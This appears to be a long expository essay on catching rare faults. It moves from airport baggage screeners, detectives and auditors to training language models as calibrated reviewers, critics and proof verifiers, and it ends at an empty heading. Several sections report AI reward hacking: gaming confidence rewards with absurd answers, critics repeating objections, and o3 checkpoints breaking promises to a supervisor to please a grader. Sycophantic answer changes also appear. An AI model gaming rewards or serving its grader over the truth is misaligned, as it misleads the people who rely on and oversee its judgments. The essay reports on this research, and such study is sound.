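The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and decide more quickly that nothing is there. This indicates a higher threshold for reporting a target. Eye tracking shows that they also look at fewer objects in each image, so part of the problem is that they gather less evidence.

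Suppose people wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless bags when weapons are common. If rarity raised their threshold for flagging a bag enough to increase misses from 7 to 30 percent, without affecting how well they distinguish weapons from harmless items, their false alarm rate would fall to about 1.3 percent. Among 1,000 bags, 10 of them with weapons, they would miss 3 weapons instead of about 1, but they would search 13 harmless bags instead of 99. Returning to the old threshold would add about 37 unnecessary searches for each additional weapon found, which an airport would presumably accept.

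Professionally trained screeners still miss more banned objects when those objects are rare. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth, where they were common. The screeners detected them better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where the objects were rare again. Practice could explain part of the improvement in the fifth set, since it came last. The experiment also does not show whether the improvement would last until the next day's shift.

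Wolfe and others had earlier tried seven remedies in the laboratory, such as having people work in pairs or forcing them to respond more slowly, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only remedy that increased the detection of rare targets was adding occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback on their answers. It also increased false alarms, so much of the benefit probably came from a lower threshold for reporting a target. Because the researchers controlled how often targets appeared, these experiments are much stronger evidence of cause than the inspection records. They also suggest why restaurant inspectors might become stricter after inspecting a bad kitchen, since recent faults seem to make people more ready to report the next one.

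Rewards can also help people find rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a 2023 study, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards than when all earned the same. But when a target's reward and its rarity conflicted, rarity had the stronger effect on performance. Incentives may therefore not be enough to keep checkers alert when problems are rare.

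### Planted threat images

Many airports make threats seem more common through threat image projection, which adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners then find out whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that screeners would otherwise rarely get such feedback, because real threats are so uncommon. Threat image projection also lets airports measure screeners' performance. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take more training and pass a test before they can return to screening.

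A high hit rate may only reflect a low threshold for stopping bags, so airports would also need to count how often each screener stops harmless ones. It may also reflect an ability to recognize planted images. Riz à Porta and colleagues studied a European airport where screeners caught 88 percent of the fictional threats. They asked 51 of the screeners to rate 600 of the images. After adjusting for the number of missed threats in the sample, they found that 34 percent of the images either had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65 percent when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent when it used a bag. Some screeners might therefore learn to look for badly placed images instead of weapons.

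A good score on planted images can also hide a failure to detect real threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 percent among baggage screeners, compared with 12 percent for the planted images at the European airport. The size of the gap means little because the figures come from different settings, but an airport that knew only its score on planted images could not rule out that its screeners missed real threats much more often.

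Planting test items is not always the best use of resources. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted items, known as catch trials, in a breast-screening task and found that they did not improve sensitivity compared with double screening, in which two people check each case. Double screening takes more time but does not require realistic fakes.

### Learning to recognize harmless objects

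Most training for screeners concentrates on threats. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* tested training on harmless objects instead, in four experiments. Beginners learned to recognize 14 kinds of harmless object that passengers may carry in cabin baggage, then searched simulated bags for threats. The training improved their sensitivity, also called discrimination.

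A screener who quickly recognizes a hair dryer or a pair of shoes can rule it out and concentrate on the rest. This also helps with unfamiliar threats, because the screener can notice an object that doesn't belong without having seen that particular weapon before. The participants in these experiments were novices, so experienced screeners, who already know what ordinary luggage looks like, might gain less.

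The result matters for auditors because firms train them mostly on cases that contain misstatements. An auditor who had studied the innocent reasons for a jump in December sales might dismiss false suspicions faster and recognize an explanation that didn't fit. No experiment has tested this approach on auditors, but it resembles the training by Plumlee and colleagues, who taught auditors to generate and eliminate explanations and improved their accuracy on a puzzle with a right answer.

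### Detectives and lies

Police investigators often have to judge whether a suspect is lying, and some are trained to do it. The Reid technique, a method of interviewing and interrogation common in the United States, includes guidance on signs of deception. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an experiment by Kassin and Fong that tested this guidance. Some volunteers committed one of four mock crimes and others did not, and all denied involvement in recorded interviews. Observers who watched the recordings could not, as a group, reliably tell who was lying. Those who had learned the Reid technique were less accurate and more confident than those who had not.

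*He’s guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002) used signal detection theory to separate accuracy from suspicion. Neither training nor experience affected people's ability to tell lies from truth, but both made them more likely to judge that a suspect was lying. Experienced detectives were no more accurate than students, yet they were more confident and accused more truthful suspects. If every suspect had been lying, this bias would have made the detectives appear more skilled than the students.

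The evidence on training is better than the evidence on experience. Kassin and Fong compared observers with and without training on the same interviews, so the training plausibly caused the difference. Detectives differ from students in many ways besides experience, and suspicious people may be more likely to join the police. The detectives may also have learned at work to expect guilt. If most of the suspects they normally question are guilty, a low threshold for suspecting deception would suit their job better than it suited the experiment, where they knew that as few as a quarter of the suspects might be lying.

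These studies tested a single method of lie detection, and its signs may be poor ones, so the results do not show that all such training is useless. Hobson, Mayew and colleagues told auditors about a different sign, cognitive dissonance in executives' speech, and experienced auditors became better at judging fraudulent companies. Training can help people tell liars from honest people only if it teaches signs that liars show more often. Learning signs that are equally common in both groups gives people more reasons to be suspicious without making them more accurate.

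### What feedback on known faults can do

Telling checkers to be skeptical may encourage them to look more carefully, but it doesn't show them which signs to trust. Researchers or employers who know the answer in advance can tell a checker whether a particular decision was right. This feedback is especially valuable for misses, which tend to go unnoticed in ordinary work. An auditor who accepts a forged invoice or a detective who believes a good liar may never find out.

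Feedback can also correct overconfidence. If detectives judged whether 100 suspects were lying, recorded how sure they were each time, and then learned who had lied, some might find that they were right only half the time when they felt 90 percent sure. A lecture on skepticism wouldn't show them that. But the feedback also has to cover items with nothing wrong. Screeners who hear only about the weapons they missed have every reason to flag more bags. If they also hear about their false alarms, they can learn which harmless objects resemble weapons.

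A burst of practice with many threats lowers screeners' threshold for flagging an item, which may suit airports but could lead auditors to object too often. An audit firm might need two kinds of training session, one with many faults to teach auditors what faults look like and another with a realistic proportion of faults to set their threshold.

People also tend to learn only what they practice. The University of Illinois News Bureau reports an experiment in which 16 young adults practiced finding knives in X-ray images of luggage. They improved, but the gains did not carry over when the researchers changed the sizes of the knives. With so few volunteers, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it is a reason not to assume that practice on one fault will help with another.

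Even a varied program may leave out the rarest faults. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game about finding banned items in bags, and found that players were very poor at detecting extremely rare items. Stephen Mitroff, a psychologist who has worked with the game's data, told Live Science (*Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*) that finding one target also primes people to notice similar ones, which can make them miss something different. A screener who has just caught a planted gun might overlook a bottle of explosive in the same bag. Employers can reduce these problems by planting many kinds of fault and including rare ones more often than they occur in practice, though they have to think of the faults first.

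## Training language models to doubt the work they review

Auditors rarely find out whether a doubt was justified, but researchers can show a language model such as ChatGPT thousands of pieces of work with known faults. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives each attempt a numerical reward. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely.

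The hard part is choosing what to reward. If a reviewing model earned a point for every fault it found and lost nothing for false alarms, it would learn to object to everything.

### Scoring stated confidence

One approach is to have the model state a probability and then grade that probability against what happened. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, so researchers subtract it from the model's reward.

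Suppose a reviewer has to state the probability that an account contains a misstatement. Call the true probability, given the evidence, p and the stated one q. The score is (1 − q)² if the account is misstated and q² if it is sound, so the average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term, p(1 − p), is the same whatever the reviewer reports, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. The reviewer therefore gets the lowest, and so best, average score by reporting the true probability. In the earlier example, an account with duplicate invoice numbers had a 14 percent chance of being misstated. Reporting 14 percent gives an average score of 0.12, while reporting 89 percent, as an auditor who forgot the base rate might, gives 0.68.

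Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Another is the logarithmic score, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes more severely. A model that is 90 percent sure and wrong loses 2.3 points, and one that is 99 percent sure and wrong loses 4.6. A model that claimed certainty and was wrong would lose infinitely many points, so researchers cap the loss.

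In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the logarithmic score to train a small version of Meta's language model Llama 3. The model first answered a trivia question. The researchers then held the answer fixed while the model rated its confidence in it from 0 to 10, and they based the reward on that rating and whether the answer was right. Training cut the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.35 to 0.02.

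The training improved Llama's discrimination, or its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as its calibration. A low calibration error alone would not show this, because Llama answered 63 percent of the questions correctly and could have achieved perfect calibration by giving every answer a confidence of 63 percent. That would not help anyone find the mistakes. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. Llama's rose from 0.59 to 0.86, equivalent to a rise in d′ from about 0.3 to 1.5 if suspicion follows the usual bell curves.

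Much of the necessary information was probably in the model before training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested a method that asks an untrained model the same question repeatedly and uses agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. This method reached an AUROC of 0.82, so training may mainly have taught the model to express in one number what could already be inferred from its repeated answers.

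Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to improve both its answers and the calibration of its stated confidence. They gave it 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier score. Without the point for correctness, the model could earn more by giving deliberately absurd answers with zero confidence. Such an answer has a perfect Brier score of 0, whereas an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right and a stated confidence of 70 percent averages 0.21.

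With the extra point, a calibrated answer that has a probability p of being right earns an average of

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This always increases with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer. The logarithmic score would not work here, because an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, which is worse than the zero for an absurd answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the answer before the model stated its confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrates that models can exploit confidence rewards on practical datasets. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended.

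Damani and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on those questions and on six unfamiliar question sets on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and science.

| Reward used in training | Calibration error, familiar questions | AUROC, familiar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions | AUROC, unfamiliar questions |
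|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correct answers and calibration | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on the familiar questions was about the same with either reward, at 63 and 62 percent. A reward of one point for every correct answer does not encourage a model to express doubt, because a lucky guess earns the same point as a well-founded answer. After training with this reward, the model's stated confidence had no connection to whether its answers were right. Asking that model to analyze its own uncertainty helped much less than changing the reward, lowering its calibration error on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

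### Doubting other people's work

Both experiments tested models on their own answers, so neither shows that the method would produce a good reviewer. The mathematics still applies, because a reviewer can also state the probability that someone else's work is faulty. A reviewer also cannot raise its score by making the work worse, which removes the incentive to give absurd answers. But Damani and colleagues suggest that their model may have handled unfamiliar questions well partly because it estimated its confidence with the same internal processes that had solved the problem. A model that reviews someone else's work does not have that advantage.

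*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that models that judge other models' answers need calibration too, and that their scores should stay calibrated as the model under review changes during training. Ordinary judges are badly overconfident, as measured by the probabilities they assign to their next word, and the order of the options can change their verdicts.

*RoboJev* (2026) describes a judge that looks at images of a robot attempting a task and estimates the probability that it succeeded. Its calibration error was 0.03 on a familiar kind of robot and 0.15 in unfamiliar settings, where it was too doubtful and often underestimated the chance of success. The paper recommends checking such a judge on examples with known outcomes from a new setting before choosing a threshold there.

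Results on unfamiliar questions are mixed in the other studies as well. Training on trivia reduced the calibration error of Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions. On common-sense questions the error barely changed (0.28 before, 0.29 after), although the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning, also improved calibration on new tasks but describes such calibration as still challenging.

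Calibration can even improve while discrimination gets worse. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models first learned from examples of suitable confidence statements, without reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar tasks, their calibration error fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but their AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The models expressed less confidence overall and were slightly worse at identifying which answers deserved doubt. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate confidence gave the best overall results. Tests of a reviewing model on new work should therefore report both measures.

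### Critics trained on planted bugs

A probability tells the author of a piece of work that something may be wrong but not what. A critic model writes out its objections, which makes it more useful but harder to grade, because someone has to decide whether each objection is right. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, made this easier by planting errors. They trained CriticGPT, an early critic at OpenAI, to review computer code that ChatGPT had written:

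1. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into the code and wrote down what was wrong with it. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The critic wrote several critiques of the altered code. The contractors, who knew where the bug was, rated whether each critique caught it, whether it was complete, whether it contained invented or trivial problems, and how helpful it was overall.
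3. A second model, called the reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the critic to write critiques that the reward model rated highly.

The critic found many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with bugs ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

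However, the models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to catch a particular bug and also more likely to contain something false. To control this, McAleese and colleagues had the critic generate 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest total of

reward model's rating + bonus × number of passages criticized

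A larger bonus selects for critiques with more objections, which include more real bugs and more false ones. It has an effect like lowering the threshold for raising an objection, and users can change it without retraining the critic.

Training did more than change how readily the model reported problems. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, CriticGPT found more of the naturally occurring bugs, and a larger share of its claims were true. Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone but invented fewer problems, because they often deleted its suggestions.

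Both sets of code contained known bugs, so these tests measured how often the critic made false claims about faulty code but not how often it objected to sound code, which an auditor would also want to know. The researchers came closer to measuring this when they ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of them not about code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor agreed 24 percent of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating, so about three-quarters of the objections did not reveal a serious problem. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of supposedly flawless answers. This suggests that the critic was good at picking out overlooked faults, though a persuasive critique may also have swayed some contractors.

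Planted errors may also differ from natural ones, as the badly placed guns in airport X-ray images do. The planted bugs were more serious on average than natural ones and harder for people to spot. Training on them still helped the critic find natural bugs, which suggests that it learned more than the contractors' habits. In a separate check, small models struggled to tell altered code from the original, but larger models did better, so a strong critic might learn to spot signs of tampering. Planting bugs still seems worthwhile. Critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about a critique's quality when they had no known bug to compare it with.

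Researchers have since found ways to reduce the need for human ratings. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one model critiques code written by another, which then revises it. With a trained critic, the share of difficult programming problems solved rose from 7.9 to 11.8 percent, and to 15.2 percent after three rounds of criticism. Few revisions broke a correct solution, which suggests that the critic was not simply demanding changes.

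A critic trained mainly to help the author may get worse at judging the work. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics first to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then to give helpful feedback. When the researchers removed the second stage's reward for correct judgments, along with a limit on how far the critic could drift from its earlier training, the critic's judgments became much less accurate. This is some evidence that critics need a separate reward for judging correctly.

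### How rewards set the threshold

A model rewarded only for the faults it finds learns to raise too many objections. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a critic that was first rewarded for covering as many of the points in human critiques as possible. It learned to write an excessive number of objections, and its reward rose while its scores on other tests fell. The reward was then changed to penalize unnecessary points as well, but late in a long training run the critic learned to exploit that measure too, by repeating the same criticism.

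Rewarding correct verdicts avoids this problem but sets its own threshold. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge whether coding agents, which are models that write and run software, have completed a task. The model earns 1 point if its verdict matches the results of a set of tests and loses 1 point otherwise. If the chance of a fault is p, rejecting the work earns an average of 2p − 1 points and approving it earns 1 − 2p. The model therefore does best by rejecting work only when a fault is more likely than not. That threshold suits someone who considers approving faulty work and rejecting sound work equally bad. An auditor whose cutoff is 5 percent would want a different reward, or a model that reports a calibrated probability and leaves the decision to the auditor.

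Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, took these costs into account when they trained a successor to CriticGPT at OpenAI. Suppose a real bug would cost S if nobody caught it, checking the reviewer's comment costs V, and a false alarm does further damage F, for example by making programmers trust the reviewer less. A comment is then worth making if

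p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0, or p > (V + F) / (S + F)

where p is the chance that the comment is right. If a bug would cost ten hours, checking takes one hour and a false alarm does the equivalent of two hours' damage, the reviewer should speak up when it is at least 25 percent sure. Without the extra damage, the cutoff would be 10 percent, as in the simpler rule for following up red flags.

The best threshold also depends on who reads the objections. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive checker for grading code while a model is in training, because nobody has to read its false alarms. They want a separate reviewer for objections that people will read, and they warn that a model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may become too cautious in its own work. In their comparison, a later version of the reviewer found more real bugs and raised fewer false alarms than a general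 model with the same access to the code, so it had also become better at telling bugs from correct code.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) showed how easily the wrong rewards can produce a reviewer that approves nearly everything or objects too much. They gave two small models Python functions, half of them correct and half with a planted bug. If a model said a function was correct, it received a fixed reward whether or not it was right, to imitate bugs that tests miss. If it said the function was buggy, it also had to supply an input that made the function fail. It received a reward of a different size if the input worked and nothing if it didn't.

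Before training, about 73 percent of the inputs one model gave to prove a bug worked. If a proven bug and an approval had each earned 1 point, reporting a bug would have earned the model 0.73 points on average, while overlooking it would have earned 1. A proven bug therefore had to earn at least 1.4 times as much as an approval to make reporting worthwhile. Auditors face a similar choice when their supervisors reward only the doubts that turn up a misstatement.

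When the average reward for reporting a real bug was larger than the reward for approving the function, the models did not learn to approve nearly all faulty functions. But when it was three times as large, they labeled about half of the correct functions buggy. They did so even though a false alarm never earned a reward, since no input can make a correct function fail. The large reward seems to have made the models more inclined to report bugs in any function. When the reward for reporting was twice that for approving, the models recognized correct functions about as often as they had before training. Bottman and Oblomkov's main measure covers only faulty items, so for code they also report results on correct functions.

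The two researchers ran similar experiments on simple logic puzzles. In one set of runs, the model ended up giving the easily rewarded answer almost every time, but a simple classifier that read its internal activity could still identify the right answer. The training had mostly changed the model's reports rather than its ability to detect the right answer. They also found that it helps to start with a generous reward for proven answers and reduce it once the model gets better at proving them.

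### Checking the alleged faults

A reviewer can also reach the right verdict for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this when they trained a verifier of mathematical proofs at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The verifier lists the faults it finds in a proof and then gives it a score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored the same proofs, and the verifier's first reward was

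1 − |verifier's score − mathematicians' score|

This discourages the verifier from rejecting sound proofs, because a score that is too low reduces its reward. But if a proof deserves a 0 because of an error in its fourth step, a verifier that gives it a 0 receives the full reward even if it reports a nonexistent error in the second step instead. Someone who used that report to repair the proof would change a sound step and leave the real error in place.

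The researchers therefore added a second check. Mathematicians rated a sample of the verifier's analyses on whether the alleged faults existed and justified the score. Another model, the meta-verifier, learned to give similar ratings from 0 to 1. The researchers multiplied the verifier's original reward by this rating, so a correct score with entirely invented reasons would earn nothing. After training with this reward, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs were as accurate as before.

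On this evidence, the second check improved the verifier's reasons but not its ability to tell good proofs from bad ones. Better reasons still help anyone who has to act on them. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it, so the ratings may exaggerate the improvement. Ratings from mathematicians who had not supplied the training data would have been a better test.

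Shao and colleagues also used the second check to grade new proofs automatically. The verifier analyzed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked each reported fault several times. A low score counted only if enough analyses gave it and a majority of checks confirmed each of those analyses. If no reported fault was confirmed, the proof received full marks. The researchers sent unclear cases to human experts or left them out of the training data. This procedure lets the verifier flag possible faults readily, because the later checks can reject groundless ones. The researchers say that its labels agreed well with those of experts.

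*ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that rewarding a verifier for correct verdicts can reinforce poor reasoning. During training, the verifier may begin to repeat itself, interrupt itself or give abrupt verdicts, but it still earns a reward when it occasionally reaches the correct one. Adding another model to detect these habits kept the training stable for more than 300 steps.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also uses a meta-verifier to reward its verifier, then runs the verifier eight times on each proof and accepts the proof only if all eight runs accept it. If each run independently had a 40 percent chance of catching a subtle flaw, at least one of the eight would catch it 98 percent of the time. But if each run also had a 5 percent chance of rejecting a sound proof, the eight together would reject 34 percent of sound proofs. In practice the runs probably share many mistakes, so both figures would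 be lower. The full system scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, well above OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the extra strictness seems to have been worthwhile on those proofs.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 leading models on competition proofs with deliberately inserted errors, and none of them matched expert graders. Training on proofs that another system had designed to fool graders brought the models closer to the experts.

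### Pleasing the grader

A language model trained to review work may learn to give whatever verdicts its grader rewards instead of checking the work. This is hard to detect, because a model that does this behaves the same as an honest one as long as the grader rewards correct verdicts. Their behavior differs only when the grader makes mistakes or is absent.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards honesty, and the other described a grader that rewards finishing the task. In both sets, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete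 a coding task. If the model ignored what the grader rewarded, the two copies should have behaved alike or followed the leadership.

The researchers applied the test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. More reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. Training another model to cheat on tests also raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences, from 33 to 86 percentage points.

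Højmark and colleagues did not test models that review work, but a reviewer could acquire the same tendency. It might invent objections if its graders were usually impressed by long lists of faults, or overlook real problems if they preferred reassurance. It would look well trained as long as the graders' preferences happened to match the truth. Researchers could test for this with the same method, by leading one copy of a reviewer to expect a grader that likes objections and another to expect one that likes approvals, then giving both the same mixture of sound and faulty work. If the reviewer judged the work on its merits, the two copies would give nearly the same verdicts.

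How much this matters depends on the grader. In *ExecuCritic* (2026), the critic's reward depends on the result of running the program, and the researchers saw no reward hacking. They think this may be because a critic's argument cannot change how the program runs. A meta-verifier or a human rater is easier to sway with a plausible argument. Many audit judgments, such as whether a bank's estimate of its bad loans is reasonable, cannot be checked by anything like running a program.

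### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

When a reviewer raises an objection, the author usually replies. Suppose a reviewing model questions a sale that has no delivery note, and the finance director explains that the customer collected the goods. The model should accept the explanation if a signed collection slip supports it, and keep questioning the sale if the director only sounds confident. Accepting every reply would make the model useless as a skeptic, but it has to accept some or it will keep pursuing innocent discrepancies.

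Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models both to hold firm and to change their minds when they should. Two models discussed a trivia question, and at each turn they produced several alternative replies, some more stubborn and some more accepting, which formed a tree of possible conversations. Each reply earned a point if it gave the right answer, plus a point for every right answer that followed from it in the tree. The researchers then paired alternative replies that gave different answers and trained the model to prefer the one with more points. They used equal numbers of cases in which the model should hold firm and in which it should change its mind.

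They compared this balanced training with training on only one kind of case. The table shows results for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. In half of the test conversations, the model had answered correctly and was then given a wrong argument against its answer. In the other half, it had answered incorrectly and was then corrected.

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Overall |
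|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Balanced training improved both kinds of response, which simply making the model more or less stubborn could not do. Training only to resist did not even help this model keep its right answers, partly because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer questions. In a smaller model, Mistral-7B, training only to resist raised the share of right answers it kept from 25 to 65 percent but cut the share of corrections it accepted from 66 to 22 percent, so its overall accuracy hardly changed.

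In a test where an opponent argued for false claims, the large model originally adopted 61 percent of them, compared with 15 percent after resistance training and 23 percent after balanced training. The resistance-trained version did best on this test but also rejected most valid corrections, so someone who tested only resistance would have chosen the wrong method.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied what made a balanced model change its answer. For a smaller version of Llama, they could predict the decision 96 percent of the time from the probabilities the model assigned to its original answer and the proposed one. How confident the other side sounded made no significant difference. The model appeared to compare the plausibility of the two answers, which is close to what an auditor should do under the neutral view. This only works well when the model's own knowledge is a reasonable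 guide, as it often is for trivia. A reviewer with no independent knowledge of the wholesaler's customers would have to judge the explanation from the documents.

More recent work assigns a separate reward or penalty to each outcome of a challenge. *ReCrit* (2026) gives a model a large reward for correcting a wrong answer and a smaller one for keeping a right answer. It imposes a large penalty for abandoning a right answer and a small one for remaining wrong. The last penalty is small because a model may lack the knowledge to answer correctly, and a larger penalty could teach it to change its answers at random. The relative sizes of the rewards and penalties determine how confident the model should be before it changes an answer, so this method also has to set a threshold.

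*Room to Reconsider* (2026) measured how often models corrected wrong answers when challenged, as well as how often they abandoned right ones. Earlier studies of sycophancy, models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear, had mostly counted only the abandoned right answers. The balance between corrections and abandoned answers depended on how much a model could write before giving its final answer. When it had room to reason, even a challenge with no new information could help it find its own mistakes. The paper also cites research in which suppressing sycophancy inside a model made it less likely to agree with users who were right. A reviewing model treated this way might look more independent but be harder to correct.

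## Skeptical instructions and reviewing models in use

Most people who use a language model as a reviewer cannot retrain it, but they can change its prompt. By default, models tend to approve what they review. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. A prompt that tells the model to be critical may counter this tendency. Like the prompts that researchers gave auditors, it may improve the model's judgment or only make the model more likely to object.

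### Telling a model to be strict

*Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) tested models on programming questions with false premises. The models flagged far more of the errors when the prompt told them to check the premises first. Without that instruction, even DeepSeek-R1, one of the better models, flagged only 57 percent. So the models could detect many errors that they did not flag unprompted. But the higher detection rate may have come with more false alarms.

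Models move their threshold when prompted to. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models that label material as safe or unsafe. Replacing strict wording with lenient wording changed their verdicts on 32 to 71 percent of items, and at least 99 percent of the changes were from unsafe to safe. Even among items the researchers considered clear, 30 to 68 percent of verdicts changed.

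A prompt can have this effect without mentioning strictness. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judging models had a leniency rate of 81 percent with a basic prompt and 52 percent with a long, detailed one, although their accuracy was similar.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) measured discrimination directly by having a simulated user disagree with seven models' answers to questions, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Changing an answer after a correct challenge counted as a hit, and after a wrong one as a false alarm. One prompt told the models to change an answer only if re-examining the question or checkable evidence supported the change. This instruction is close to the neutral view of skepticism. It mostly affected how readily the models changed their answers, and it improved discrimination in only one of the seven.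 Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had improved responses to both kinds of challenge by training on a balanced set of cases, so a sensible rule in the prompt may not replace training in how to apply it.

### Asking for explanations and fixes

People often prompt a model reviewer to justify its verdict, hoping this will make it think harder. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this on correct and buggy versions of the same short Python programs. In one prompt, they asked the model only whether the program met its written requirement. In a longer one, they also told it to explain the problem and fix the code if it answered no.

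Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and added some Java programs. The original experiment's code never ran the tests for one of the three sets of problems, and some programs labeled correct were faulty. Farrag therefore removed programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests, then searched the rejected programs for bugs those tests had missed. The table gives average results, including Farrag's averages of the original figures.

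| Models and labels | Correct code rejected: verdict only | Correct code rejected: explain and fix | Bugs missed: verdict only | Bugs missed: explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Farrag's models, labels checked by tests | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Farrag's models, after the further search | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

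The longer prompt increased false alarms in every case. It also reduced missed bugs in the original study, but the small reduction among the newer models could be due to chance. The original study's averages imply that d′ fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. For the newer models, d′ was much higher and changed little. Asking for an explanation and a fix therefore seems to have lowered the threshold for reporting a bug without making the models better at telling faulty code from correct code.

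Some of the apparent false alarms were correct. Farrag's search found 39 more faulty programs among those the models had rejected, and in 29 cases a model had named the actual defect. A study can therefore penalize a reviewer for finding a real fault that is missing from its answer key.

The longer prompt may still be worthwhile for a programmer who will use the explanations. Farrag estimates that if 10 of every 100 programs had bugs, it would add about 2 false rejections and supply about 9 fixes that passed the tests. False rejections also rose less with stronger models. On the labels checked by tests, the longer prompt raised them by 7.8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but by only 1.9 points for the larger Claude Opus.

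### Prompts and evidence that improve the checking

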